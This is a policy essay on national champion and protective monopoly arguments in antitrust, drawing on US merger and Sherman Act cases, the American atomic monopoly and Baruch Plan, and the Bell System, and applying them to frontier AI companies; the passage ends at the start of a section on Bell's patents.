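# National champion and protective monopoly arguments applied to frontier AI companies

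## What the argument says and why antitrust law resists it

A protective monopoly argument is the claim that society should tolerate the dominance of one company or state because that dominance protects society from a worse actor, such as a foreign rival, a reckless competitor, or whoever would get hold of a dangerous technology if control of it spread. The phrase is not a legal term. Politicians, generals and executives have made the argument for the American atomic monopoly after 1945, the Bell telephone system, merged defense contractors, European train makers and American technology companies. They now make it for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A national champion is a company that a government favors, or shields from competition law, so that it can compete with foreign rivals.

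Google made a compact version of this argument in April 2025. A federal court had found that the company had illegally maintained its monopoly in online search, and the judge was about to choose a remedy, which is what a court or agency orders to restore competition. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and share search data with rivals. In a blog post titled *DOJ's sweeping remedies would harm America's economy and technological leadership*, Google objected that the United States was in a "fiercely competitive global race with China" and that the plan would hold back a company at the front of it. It said that sharing search data would pass people's private queries to firms with weaker security, where "bad actors" could exploit them. Google also disputed the ruling and said that competition was thriving. Its points about China and data security are different, because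 someone could accept them and still think Google is a monopolist.

### Three worse actors, five steps

The passage about China is the national champion form of the argument, which is more than a century old. In an essay on antitrust and national security, Laskai and Foster quote Theodore Roosevelt, remembered as a breaker of trusts, warning in the 1912 election that if Americans insisted on subdividing their industries "we shall be defeated in the world's markets". The worse actor here is identifiable, and anyone can compare its products with the champion's. It is also outside domestic law, so a government cannot simply order it to behave.

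The reckless competitor form of the argument concerns a domestic rival that would cut corners if it caught up. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) writes that companies under commercial pressure sacrifice safety to ship the next product, and that each is afraid to slow down alone. Proponents of the protective monopoly argument conclude that one careful company, far enough ahead, would escape this pressure. Felstead instead concludes that rivals should be free to cooperate on safety testing and research. A domestic rival, unlike a foreign one, is subject to domestic regulation.

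In the unknown user form of the argument, the danger is that more suppliers mean more leaks, more careless sales and more copies, until the technology reaches a criminal or terrorist whom nobody had identified in advance. This could happen even if no company is bad. People who argue this way need only think that one supplier is easier to guard than ten, not that the dominant firm is especially virtuous. Their claim is the hardest to check because the worse actor is unidentified, and if they are right, the harm is the hardest to reverse because nobody can recall a copied design.

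Every form depends on the same five steps:

1. The worse actor is real. It exists, or soon would, and it would do the harm in question.
2. Dominance holds it back. The firm's market power (its ability to raise prices, or to lower quality or effort, without losing enough customers to make that unprofitable) must be part of what keeps the worse actor weak. A government can break up a company at home and leave a foreign rival exactly where it was.
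3. The dominant firm behaves better than the worse actor would, and goes on doing so once no competitor is pressing it.
4. The protection lasts long enough to be worth its price.
5. No cheaper measure would do as well, such as a safety rule, an export control, a subsidy or a guarded facility.

The argument fails if any one step fails. News reports may be enough to establish that the worse actor exists, but whether dominance holds it back depends on what would have happened without the monopoly, which nobody can observe.

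The American aluminum industry shows how the third step can fail even when there is no doubt about the enemy. Before the United States entered the Second World War, Thurman Arnold, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, complained that powerful groups in basic industries were holding down production because expansion would endanger their later control of the market. Laskai and Foster recount that President Franklin Roosevelt, angry at how slowly the aluminum producer Alcoa was adding output for the military, told the attorney general to revive a stalled case against it. Alcoa had a patriotic reason to expand, but as a near-monopolist it also had a commercial reason not to. The government eventually met the shortage by building its own aluminum plants, with Alcoa's help.

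### What American antitrust law forbids

American antitrust law has three core prohibitions, according to the textbook summary that Felstead quotes. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, such as a pact among competitors to fix prices. Section 2 bans "monopolization", the improper creation or maintenance of monopoly power. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 bans mergers and acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce these rules, and state attorneys general and private parties can also sue. Disputes that are not settled generally go before a judge, so much depends on which defenses judges will consider.

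The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its guidance that a company may lawfully have a monopoly, charge high prices and compete aggressively, but breaks the law if it gains or keeps the monopoly by unreasonable methods. According to other FTC guidance, winning a market through better products or sharper business sense is lawful, while winning it through exclusionary acts may not be. These acts include exclusive supply contracts, below-cost pricing meant to drive out rivals, and forcing buyers of one product to take another.

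Under merger control, competition authorities can block a merger or attach conditions to it if it would probably make the market less competitive, even if neither firm has engaged in misconduct. A firm may lawfully grow to 60 percent of a market by outselling its rivals, while a merger that gives two firms a combined 36 percent may be unlawful.

A company that has simply outgrown its rivals doesn't need a protective monopoly argument in an American court. The argument comes up when two companies want to merge, when competitors want to make an agreement, or when a company that has broken antitrust law faces a remedy, as Google did. The leading cases in which the Supreme Court refused to trade competition for other public benefits involved a merger and an agreement among competitors.

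### The Philadelphia banks

In November 1960 the Philadelphia National Bank and the Girard Trust Corn Exchange Bank agreed to merge. They were the second and third largest of 42 commercial banks in the city and its three neighboring counties. Together they would have been the largest, with about 36 percent of the area's bank assets and deposits and 34 percent of its loans. The Comptroller of the Currency, the regulator who had to decide, approved the merger even though the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the attorney general had all advised him that it would substantially lessen competition. The Justice Department sued and lost at trial, but the U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), ordered the lower court to stop the merger.

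Justice William Brennan's opinion held that a court must block a merger that gives one firm an undue share of the market and significantly increases concentration, unless clear evidence shows that competition will not suffer. He conservatively estimated the merged bank's share at 30 percent or more and found that enough. The merger would have raised the two largest banks' combined share from 44 percent to 59. Brennan wanted a test that businesses could predict and that did not require a full economic inquiry in every case.

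The banks then claimed three benefits from the merger. They said they needed it to follow customers moving to the suburbs, and Brennan answered that they could open new branches there. They also said that a bigger bank could compete with the New York banks for very large loans, which is a national champion argument on the scale of a city. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this reasoning would let every firm in an industry keep merging until it matched the leader. Even if all of Philadelphia's commercial banks became one, it would still be smaller than the largest bank in New York. The city's two biggest banks could already lend $8 million each to a single borrower, and the local companies that wanted more were large enough to borrow elsewhere. These replies rest on the facts that less drastic measures were available and that competition from the New York banks did little harm.

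Last, the banks argued that Philadelphia needed a larger bank to attract business and develop its economy. Brennan did not dispute this, but the Court held that a merger that may substantially lessen competition is unlawful even if a full tally of its "social or economic debits and credits" would come out in its favor. Brennan reasoned that judges are not ordinarily competent to make a value choice of that size, and that Congress had already made it when it strengthened the merger law in 1950, presumably aware that the country would sometimes be worse off as a result. He left open an exception for mergers necessary to avert a danger to a bank's liquidity or solvency, but neither Philadelphia bank was in such danger.

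### The engineers

Fifteen years later the U.S. Supreme Court, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), considered a defense based on public safety. About 12,000 of the society's 69,000 members were consulting engineers, who designed bridges, factories, airports and office buildings for clients. The society's code of ethics forbade them to give a prospective client any price information that would let the client compare engineers. The client had to choose an engineer on reputation and discuss the fee afterwards. If the client insisted on competing bids, the engineer had to try to change the client's mind and withdraw if that failed.

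The government sued in 1972. The society admitted the facts and replied that the ban protected the public. It argued that designing an economical structure takes more engineering work than designing a wasteful one, so engineers who had to bid low would skimp on design, and awarding jobs to the lowest bidder would endanger lives. This is the reckless competitor form of the argument, with the cut-rate engineer as the worse actor. The trial court struck down the ban without any finding on whether competition had ever produced dangerous work, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case to decide whether the trial court should have examined that question first.

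In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's defense of its ban on competitive bidding. Justice John Paul Stevens noted that the Sherman Act, read literally, outlaws every contract, since every contract restrains someone. Courts therefore condemn only unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements as illegal on their face and judge others under the rule of reason, by studying the industry and the agreement's history and purpose. Stevens held that the only question is whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether it has a sensible justification, as the society argued. The society's own defense implied that the ban suppressed competition, because the ban could protect the quality of engineering only by keeping fees from falling.

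Stevens called the safety defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had judged that competition improves every part of a bargain, including safety and durability, and courts may not reopen that judgment even if competition sometimes fails to do so. An exception for dangerous goods would also have no natural limit. Stevens listed cars, drugs, food, aircraft parts and heavy equipment. He concluded that judges cannot protect the public indirectly "by conferring monopoly privileges on the manufacturers". An industry that thinks it is special should ask Congress for an exemption, as farm cooperatives, insurers and newspapers had done successfully.

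The ruling is narrower than it may sound. Any customer could still choose an engineer on reputation and pay more, and any engineer could decide alone not to quote a price. Congress had told federal agencies to select engineers in much the way the society liked. The U.S. Supreme Court also left room for a narrower ethical rule aimed at deceptively low bids. But the society could not impose its view of competition on every buyer. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, agreed with the result but thought the reasoning went too far in suggesting that the law forbids any professional ethics rule with an overall anticompetitive effect.

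The 1978 decision still shapes the debate over AI. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), antitrust experts considered whether rival AI companies may agree to slow the release of new capabilities. One said the decision arguably bars agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

### The case for counting security and safety

Both opinions leave open the possibility that the defendants were right about the world. If they were, a judge who refuses to count the benefit gets the total wrong. Suppose a monopoly costs its customers $10 billion a year in higher prices and lowers the yearly chance of a $2 trillion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The protection is worth $20 billion a year, twice what it costs, and a court that looks only at competition will destroy it. (If a safety rule costing $1 billion would lower the risk just as much, the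 court should break up the monopoly after all, and that too is something it learns only by looking.)

Stevens's answer, that competition improves safety along with everything else, works best when buyers can judge the risk and bear it themselves, as when someone buys a ladder. But drivers who cross a bridge did not choose its engineer, and the victims of a stolen weapon design had no part in the sale. Economists call such harms to third parties externalities, and they are the standard reason to expect an unregulated market to supply too much of something dangerous. The presumption in favor of competition is therefore weakest in the cases where people make the protective monopoly argument most seriously.

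Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting in the bank case, wrote that a bank failure is a community disaster that strikes depositors first and then spreads, and that members of Congress had blamed excessive competition for the panic of 1907 and the collapses of the 1930s. He therefore read the Bank Merger Act of 1960 as directing regulators to treat competition as one factor among several. Congress moved partway toward this view in 1966, when it allowed an anticompetitive bank merger to go ahead if its benefits to "the convenience and needs of the community" clearly outweighed the harm. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, in *United States v. Provident National Bank* (1968), wrote that the amendment "created a new defense for anticompetitive mergers". According to a FindLaw case summary, the 1966 act gave no immunity to a merger then before the courts and required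 judges to apply the new test. So judges can do the weighing that Brennan thought beyond them, at least when a statute specifies what to weigh and how clearly the benefits must outweigh the harm.

National security has influenced antitrust decisions even though legal doctrine excludes it. Laskai and Foster describe many cases that the government dropped or delayed. During the Second World War, the Justice Department postponed actions against Standard Oil, DuPont and General Electric. After the Suez Crisis of 1956, President Eisenhower called off a criminal investigation of the major oil companies, and the National Security Council judged antitrust enforcement "secondary to the national security interest". United Fruit and IBM also cited national security, but United Fruit won only a delay and IBM failed to persuade the enforcers. Laskai and Foster think the outcomes depended on having the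 right advocates inside the government; no one had to prove in open court that the security benefit was real.

On the other hand, the evidence for such a defense is hard to check. An outside economist can estimate the price increase, but claims about the disaster, its likelihood and the monopoly's effect on it usually come from the company that wants to keep the monopoly, often from files that the other side cannot see. Once the defense succeeds, companies will also raise it in every later case. These are good reasons for judges not to decide the question without a statute, but somebody should still examine it, which hardly anybody did in the wartime and Suez cases.

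### Do dominant firms innovate more?

The national champion form usually adds the claim that large, secure firms produce the technology on which a country's strength depends. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argued the opposite in a 2021 speech quoted by Laskai and Foster, saying that American technology leadership came from competition and would have to do so again. Economists have debated this since the 1940s. Their dispute is mostly about how much firms invent, not how carefully they handle a dangerous invention, so it has little bearing on the reckless competitor and unknown user forms.

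Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that firms under perfect competition have no profit to pay for research and no prospect of a reward large enough to justify the risk. Large firms with some power over price have the profit and can expect the reward. He expected new products and methods to keep displacing dominant firms, and he thought this threat would discipline even a monopolist.

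Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a competitive firm would, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. In a market where buyers want 100 minus P units at a price of P dollars and each unit costs $60 to make, a monopolist charges $80, sells 20 units and earns $400. If an invention cuts the cost to $50, the monopolist charges $75, sells 25 units and earns $625, a gain of $225. If many firms compete instead, the price is $60. An inventor who alone can produce at $50 matches that price, sells 40 units and earns $400, which is $175 more than the monopolist gains. Society would gain $450 if everyone could buy at the new cost, more than either inventor does.

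Arrow's monopolist is safe from entry. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery worked out what happens when an outsider will get the invention if the monopolist does not. In the example, the outsider would take the whole market, so the monopolist chooses between $625 and nothing and has more reason to invent than the outsider does. The threat of entry restores its incentive. This is a problem for anyone who wants a champion to be both innovative and secure, because the more its dominance holds rivals back, the less it has to fear from them. A champion that still faces a strong foreign rival keeps the incentive, provided the government does not shelter it from that rival too.

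In 2005, Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom, Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and Peter Howitt tried to reconcile the two positions with data on British industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, in an upside-down U. They argued that the effect depends on how close the firms in an industry are to one another. Tougher competition pushes neck-and-neck firms to innovate to get ahead, but it discourages firms that trail a leader by shrinking the profit they could expect from catching up, so they stop trying. In 2013, Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis for American manufacturers and found only a mild decline in innovation as competition grew.

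## The Baruch Plan and the American atomic monopoly, 1945–1954

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The protective monopoly argument is strongest in this case because the monopolist was a state, the product could destroy a city, and the worse actor, Stalin's Soviet Union, plainly existed. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project (the wartime program that built the bomb), made the argument three months before the first test. In his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), he wrote that if the United States kept its lead in atomic weapons, its future would be much safer and world peace much more likely.

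Other insiders doubted that the lead would last. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years and that nobody could monopolize the raw materials. In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no single nation could have a monopoly of atomic weapons. Over the next four years the American government tried both to trade its lead for an international agreement and to prolong that lead.

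### An international monopoly

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what safeguards an agreement on international control of atomic energy would need. The committee passed the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, and executives from New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric. Their study, published in March, became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

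Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, unanimously rejected a treaty that would ban atomic bombs and rely on inspectors to enforce the ban. A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, so much of the process is the same for peaceful and military uses, and inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. One plant for separating bomb-grade uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individual staff as well as meters and accounts. Able people would not want a job looking for bad faith. An agency that did no research of its own would not recognize new methods. And each government, suspecting the others of cheating, would have a reason to cheat first.

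The consultants proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries would keep the safe work, such as medical research and some power reactors. Because only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, and would give other governments an early warning. The idea depended on the facts that a bomb needed uranium and that rich uranium deposits were rare. The Authority would also scatter its plants among many countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed.

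This was a protective monopoly too, but it would answer to all governments and protect them by making cheating visible, not by keeping its owner ahead. It had a technical flaw. The consultants hoped to "denature" uranium and plutonium by mixing in another isotope, a variant of the same element, so that the fuel would work in reactors but not in bombs. Groves and several scientists attacked this as impractical within weeks, and Zaidi and Dafoe write that the idea has not held up. The consultants also left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

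### Baruch's terms and the Soviet answer

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and rewrote its terms. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of June 14, Baruch (1946) kept the Authority but insisted on swift and certain punishment for violators. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a penalty, and Baruch wanted no veto in atomic matters. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Baruch also left more of the mining and refining to private industry and made a survey of the world's uranium and thorium one of the Authority's first tasks.

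Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its ore. Under the plan, it would have to give up both before Washington decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since the United States could abandon the process partway through with little loss to itself. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the open quarrel about the Security Council veto was beside the point, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was the threat of war, whatever the voting rules.

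Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with the opposite sequence. He proposed that countries ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the time. The veto would stay. In July he told a private committee meeting that the United States greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. Under his plan the Americans would have given up their bombs with no reliable way to learn whether the Soviets were building their own.

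The Soviet position later shifted slightly. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, traces the change through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On October 29, 1946, Molotov publicly condemned the American plan as a device for keeping the atomic monopoly. Eleven days later Stalin approved a Soviet call for permanent international inspection, though within the Security Council system. On December 30 the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan failed.

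### Did anyone mean it to pass?

Some historians think Baruch never wanted an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock, who argues that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". They themselves think he was motivated by a mixture of vanity, concern for private industry and fear that the Soviets would cheat. But they also report that historians largely agree Baruch's team did not try harder for an agreement because it preferred no deal, which would leave the United States dominant for decades, to a deal with further concessions. By mid-1946, in their account, the administration was negotiating only for propaganda.

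Moscow was no keener on an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the hardest obstacle was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for American bombers. They conclude that any one of several reasons would have been enough to make the talks fail.

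International control might have made the monopoly unnecessary, with fewer drawbacks, but Stalin would probably have rejected it in 1946 on any terms. This remains a judgment because nobody tested him with a more generous offer. The monopoly also made American officials less interested in finding out, since those who expected to be alone with the bomb for many years had little reason to make concessions for an agreement.

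### The monopoly at home

While Baruch negotiated, Congress argued about who in the United States should control atomic technology. The army backed one bill, and most Manhattan Project scientists backed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon that favored civilian control. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring strengthened the army's side. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, put civilians in charge but made the government's monopoly almost complete. A new Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly every plant able to produce it. The Act ended patents on inventions useful only for making such material or atomic weapons. It made information on these subjects secret from the moment anyone produced it and allowed the death penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States.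 Companies could take part as contractors. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, but could not own one.

Congress created this monopoly by statute, the route that Justice Stevens later recommended to the engineers. The Act barred any exchange of information about industrial uses with other countries, including allies, until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. Britain had folded its own bomb program into the Manhattan Project, and Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to go on cooperating. Few American officials knew of the agreement, and Truman ignored it when he found out. The British had also accepted a wartime rule that sent all the uranium the two countries bought jointly to American weapons plants. In the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy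 Committee*, they pointed out that this would leave them no reserve. Britain restarted its own program and tested a bomb in October 1952.

By 1954 the Soviet Union and Britain both had bombs and were working on nuclear power, so keeping American companies out of atomic energy protected much less than it had in 1946. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms build, own and operate reactors under license and allowed civilian cooperation with friendly countries. The government kept control of weapons and, for another ten years, ownership of reactor fuel. To keep a private monopoly from replacing the part of the government monopoly it had ended, Congress applied the antitrust laws to the new industry and required the Atomic Energy Commission to ask the attorney general's advice on competition before issuing a commercial license.

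### Cornering the ore

Groves relied on control of raw materials as well as secrecy. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up uranium and thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into bomb material. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), Groves's staff went through tens of thousands of documents and gathered information on more than fifty countries. Groves moved tens of millions of dollars through his personal bank account so that Congress would not notice. In 1945 Belgium granted the Trust exclusive rights to the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their ore from the Soviet Union. A private monopolist that signed such exclusive contracts to cut off a rival's supply would have risked a case under Section 2 of the Sherman Act.

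In a secret report of December 3, 1945, Groves (1945) told Secretary of War Robert Patterson that the Trust's countries controlled 97 percent of current uranium output and about 65 percent of the world's thorium. But in ten years or more, producers might work large deposits of low-grade ore if they ignored cost, and the Trust's countries held only 35 percent of those deposits. Russia and Argentina held the rest. Groves thought the Russian ore was far inferior and probably could not be mined "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

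Cornering a material works by making it so expensive that rivals give up, but Stalin wanted a bomb at any price. The first Soviet uranium came mostly from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, while geologists searched Soviet territory for more. By 1948 the mines supplied enough for industrial-scale enrichment. Steury (2005) notes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the Soviets were also working deposits in the Urals by 1946, and that their ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent uranium, compared with 50 percent or more in the best ore under American control. The Trust certainly raised the cost of the Soviet bomb and may have delayed it, but there is no good estimate of by how much.

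### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. Forecasts made during the monopoly, which Zaidi and Dafoe and Steury collect, mostly put it later:

| When | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | Other countries could catch up within four years |
| From November 1945 | Groves | Usually twenty years |
| October 1946 | U.S. intelligence analysts | Between 1950 and 1953 |
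| December 1947 | CIA | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| Late 1940s | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 |
| August 24, 1949 | CIA | Still mid-1953 |

Groves's forecast rested largely on the ore monopoly, which was a state secret, so he could tell people who disagreed that they did not know what he knew. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard thought the Soviets could find good ore, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point properly. Groves also had a low opinion of Soviet industry, which he compared in 1948 to an oxcart beside an automobile.

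The CIA's estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb became more precise but less accurate over time. Its analysts based their timetable on American experience and assumed that Soviet production was limited by the supply of ore. Early in 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was used only to make uranium metal, and the analysts calculated that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium a month. They rejected that figure because they believed the Soviets did not have enough ore. In mid-1947, a source obtained shipping papers showing three rail cars of the calcium leaving for a known uranium plant near Moscow, but the analysts still did not change their estimate. According to the National Security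 Archive, a CIA paper repeated the mid-1953 forecast three days before Truman announced the Soviet test, which had already taken place.

Espionage explains part of the gap. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team on the Manhattan Project, passed its secrets to Moscow, and Stalin decided to copy the American bomb. The Soviets also had the Smyth Report, an official American account of how the project had worked. Groves had wanted it published, and Soviet police printed 30,000 copies. Weapons and Warfare, an anonymous military history site, estimates that the spies saved the Soviets one to two years. The site is a weak source, but its estimate fits what happened next: in 1951 the Soviets tested an improved bomb that weighed half as much as the first and was twice as powerful. If the estimate is right, perfect secrecy would have moved the first Soviet test to 1950 or 1951, which is close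 to the British forecast and far from Groves's.

### What four years bought

The best argument for the monopoly is that it protected Western Europe while the region was weak. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, and the Soviet army was much larger than the forces facing it. By the time of the Soviet test, American aid was rebuilding Western Europe and the NATO alliance was four months old. If fear of the bomb kept Stalin from attacking, the four-year monopoly gave Western Europe time to make that progress. However, CIA analysts consistently judged that Stalin had no plan to attack the West, and Steury says later research has vindicated them. The bomb may have been one reason he had no such plan, but nobody can isolate its effect.

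The arsenal was also much smaller than almost anyone supposed. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 bombs against 17 Soviet cities, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year and 13 a year later. The number was so secret that the planners did not know it, and Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947. The bomb was a disappointing bargaining tool as well. Byrnes had hoped it would make the Soviets easier to deal with, and he turned to international control in late 1945 partly because it had not. The Soviets tightened their hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin while the monopoly lasted.

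The argument also depends on the monopolist behaving well. Truman did not use the bomb again, but Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favored using force to stop the Soviet atomic program. Even Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, called for the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute Truman's restraint partly to a war-weary public and the likelihood that a strike would start a general war in which the Soviet army overran Europe. They add that the Americans had few bombs, knew little about where the Soviet plants were and thought they had plenty of time. A monopolist with a bigger arsenal and better intelligence might therefore have been less restrained.

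The end of the American monopoly brought an arms race. The American government considered a huge increase in military spending and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1955. American and Soviet stocks grew from more than 100 bombs in 1949 to more than 10,000 in 1959. The monopoly had delayed this race by a few years without providing a way to avoid it. The Soviet Union did not launch the atomic attack that the monopoly's defenders had feared, though deterrence and luck may both have helped prevent it.

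### Applying the case to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study to draw lessons for powerful new technologies such as AI. They warn that it covers a single case, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome, so they pay more attention to how people reasoned. One lesson is that a frightening technology can make radical proposals respectable for a while, even to the government that would have to give up its monopoly. Another is that secrecy gives power to whoever controls the information and makes everyone's decisions worse. Groves knew more than almost anyone, yet his forecast of the first Soviet bomb was about sixteen years too late. In October 1947 some 60 percent of Americans surveyed believed that Russia was already making atomic bombs in quantity, and Zaidi and Dafoe consider the public about as mistaken as Groves, in the opposite direction. A regulator who simply trusted Groves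 would therefore have done no better than one who trusted the poll.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that most AI researchers who use the case take it as a warning. It cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which concludes that the Soviets rejected the plan because they saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and another by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which revives the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, such as that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with much weaker powers than Baruch's Authority. Current proposals for a single Western AI project are closer to what Groves wanted than to Lilienthal's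 plan, because a few allied states would keep the technology to themselves.

The objections to the analogy are substantial. States controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private firms build most AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that international organizations are badly suited to having companies as members. It also points out that nuclear energy depends on well-defined techniques and on materials found in only some parts of the world. AI is also much easier to copy. Even with a stolen design, the Soviets had to mine ore, build reactors and extract plutonium, whereas someone who steals an AI model's trained parameters has the finished product and needs only computers to run it. Congress could forbid private ownership in 1946 with little disruption because hardly anyone was selling atomic energy, but AI was already a major commercial technology when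 Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021.

This suggests that an AI company would find its lead harder to keep than the United States found its atomic monopoly, which lasted four years with the help of secrecy laws and control of most of the world's uranium output. But extra bombs add little to a country's security once it can strike back after any attack, so the Soviets could cancel most of the American advantage without matching the arsenal. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau of this kind for AI. If there is none, a lead of a few months could be worth more to its holder than the four years were to the United States, and it would be more dangerous if the holder were careless.

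## The Pentagon's defense of the Bell telephone monopoly, 1949–1984

The American government owned its atomic monopoly but left much of the work to private contractors, including another monopoly, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T). AT&T headed the Bell System, which in 1956 controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of its local ones. Its manufacturing company, Western Electric, made more than 90 percent of American telephone equipment and sold it to Bell's local operating companies. Its research company, Bell Laboratories, had invented the transistor and helped improve Allied radar in the Second World War. Bell Laboratories then ran Sandia, one of the main laboratories developing nuclear weapons (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, 2017).

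The Justice Department sued to break up the Bell System in 1949 and again in 1974, and both times the Defense Department objected. It argued that one company under one management did things for the military that several companies could not. The worse actor in this case was the Soviet Union, but nobody claimed that AT&T's dominance kept the Soviets weak by taking business from them.

### The letter that AT&T wrote

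In January 1949 the government sued AT&T and Western Electric, charging that they had monopolized telephone equipment by signing exclusive supply contracts and refusing to license patents. It wanted the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T, split Western Electric into three competing companies, and require Bell to buy equipment by competitive bidding and license its patents for reasonable royalties.

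In February 1952, during the Korean War, the president of Bell Laboratories asked Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett to help persuade the Justice Department to suspend the first antitrust case against Bell until the war ended. Harold Greene, the federal judge who tried the second case, recounts the request in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1982), drawing on a congressional investigation, and writes that the attorney general refused. Watzinger and colleagues write that Bell got its freeze. Either way, the court record shows almost no activity between late 1951 and April 1953.

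AT&T tried again when the Eisenhower administration took office. In June 1953 its general counsel met Attorney General Herbert Brownell at a judicial conference in West Virginia. According to the counsel's memorandum, Brownell wanted to "get rid of the case" and thought the company could easily find some practices to give up "with no real injury" to its business. Two weeks later Brownell received a letter from the new secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, that AT&T had written. It warned that separating Western Electric from AT&T would break up the organization on which critical defense projects depended and would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation".

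The parties settled in January 1956 through a consent decree, a settlement entered as a binding court order. A judge approved it after a brief hearing. AT&T kept Western Electric, but the decree limited the Bell System to regulated communications. Bell also had to license all its existing patents royalty-free, except to three large companies that already had agreements with it, and to license later patents for reasonable royalties. Stanley Barnes, who had helped bring the case to a close, thought confining Bell to a regulated business was enough to prevent excessive prices. The House subcommittee that investigated the decree disagreed and in 1959 called it "devoid of merit".

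Wilson's warning may still have been right, since a statement that suits a company can also be true. But Western Electric stayed with AT&T, so nobody found out whether it would have done the defense work worse as a separate company. The military bought many other weapons from companies that didn't own one another, so contracts might have been enough.

### Opening the patents

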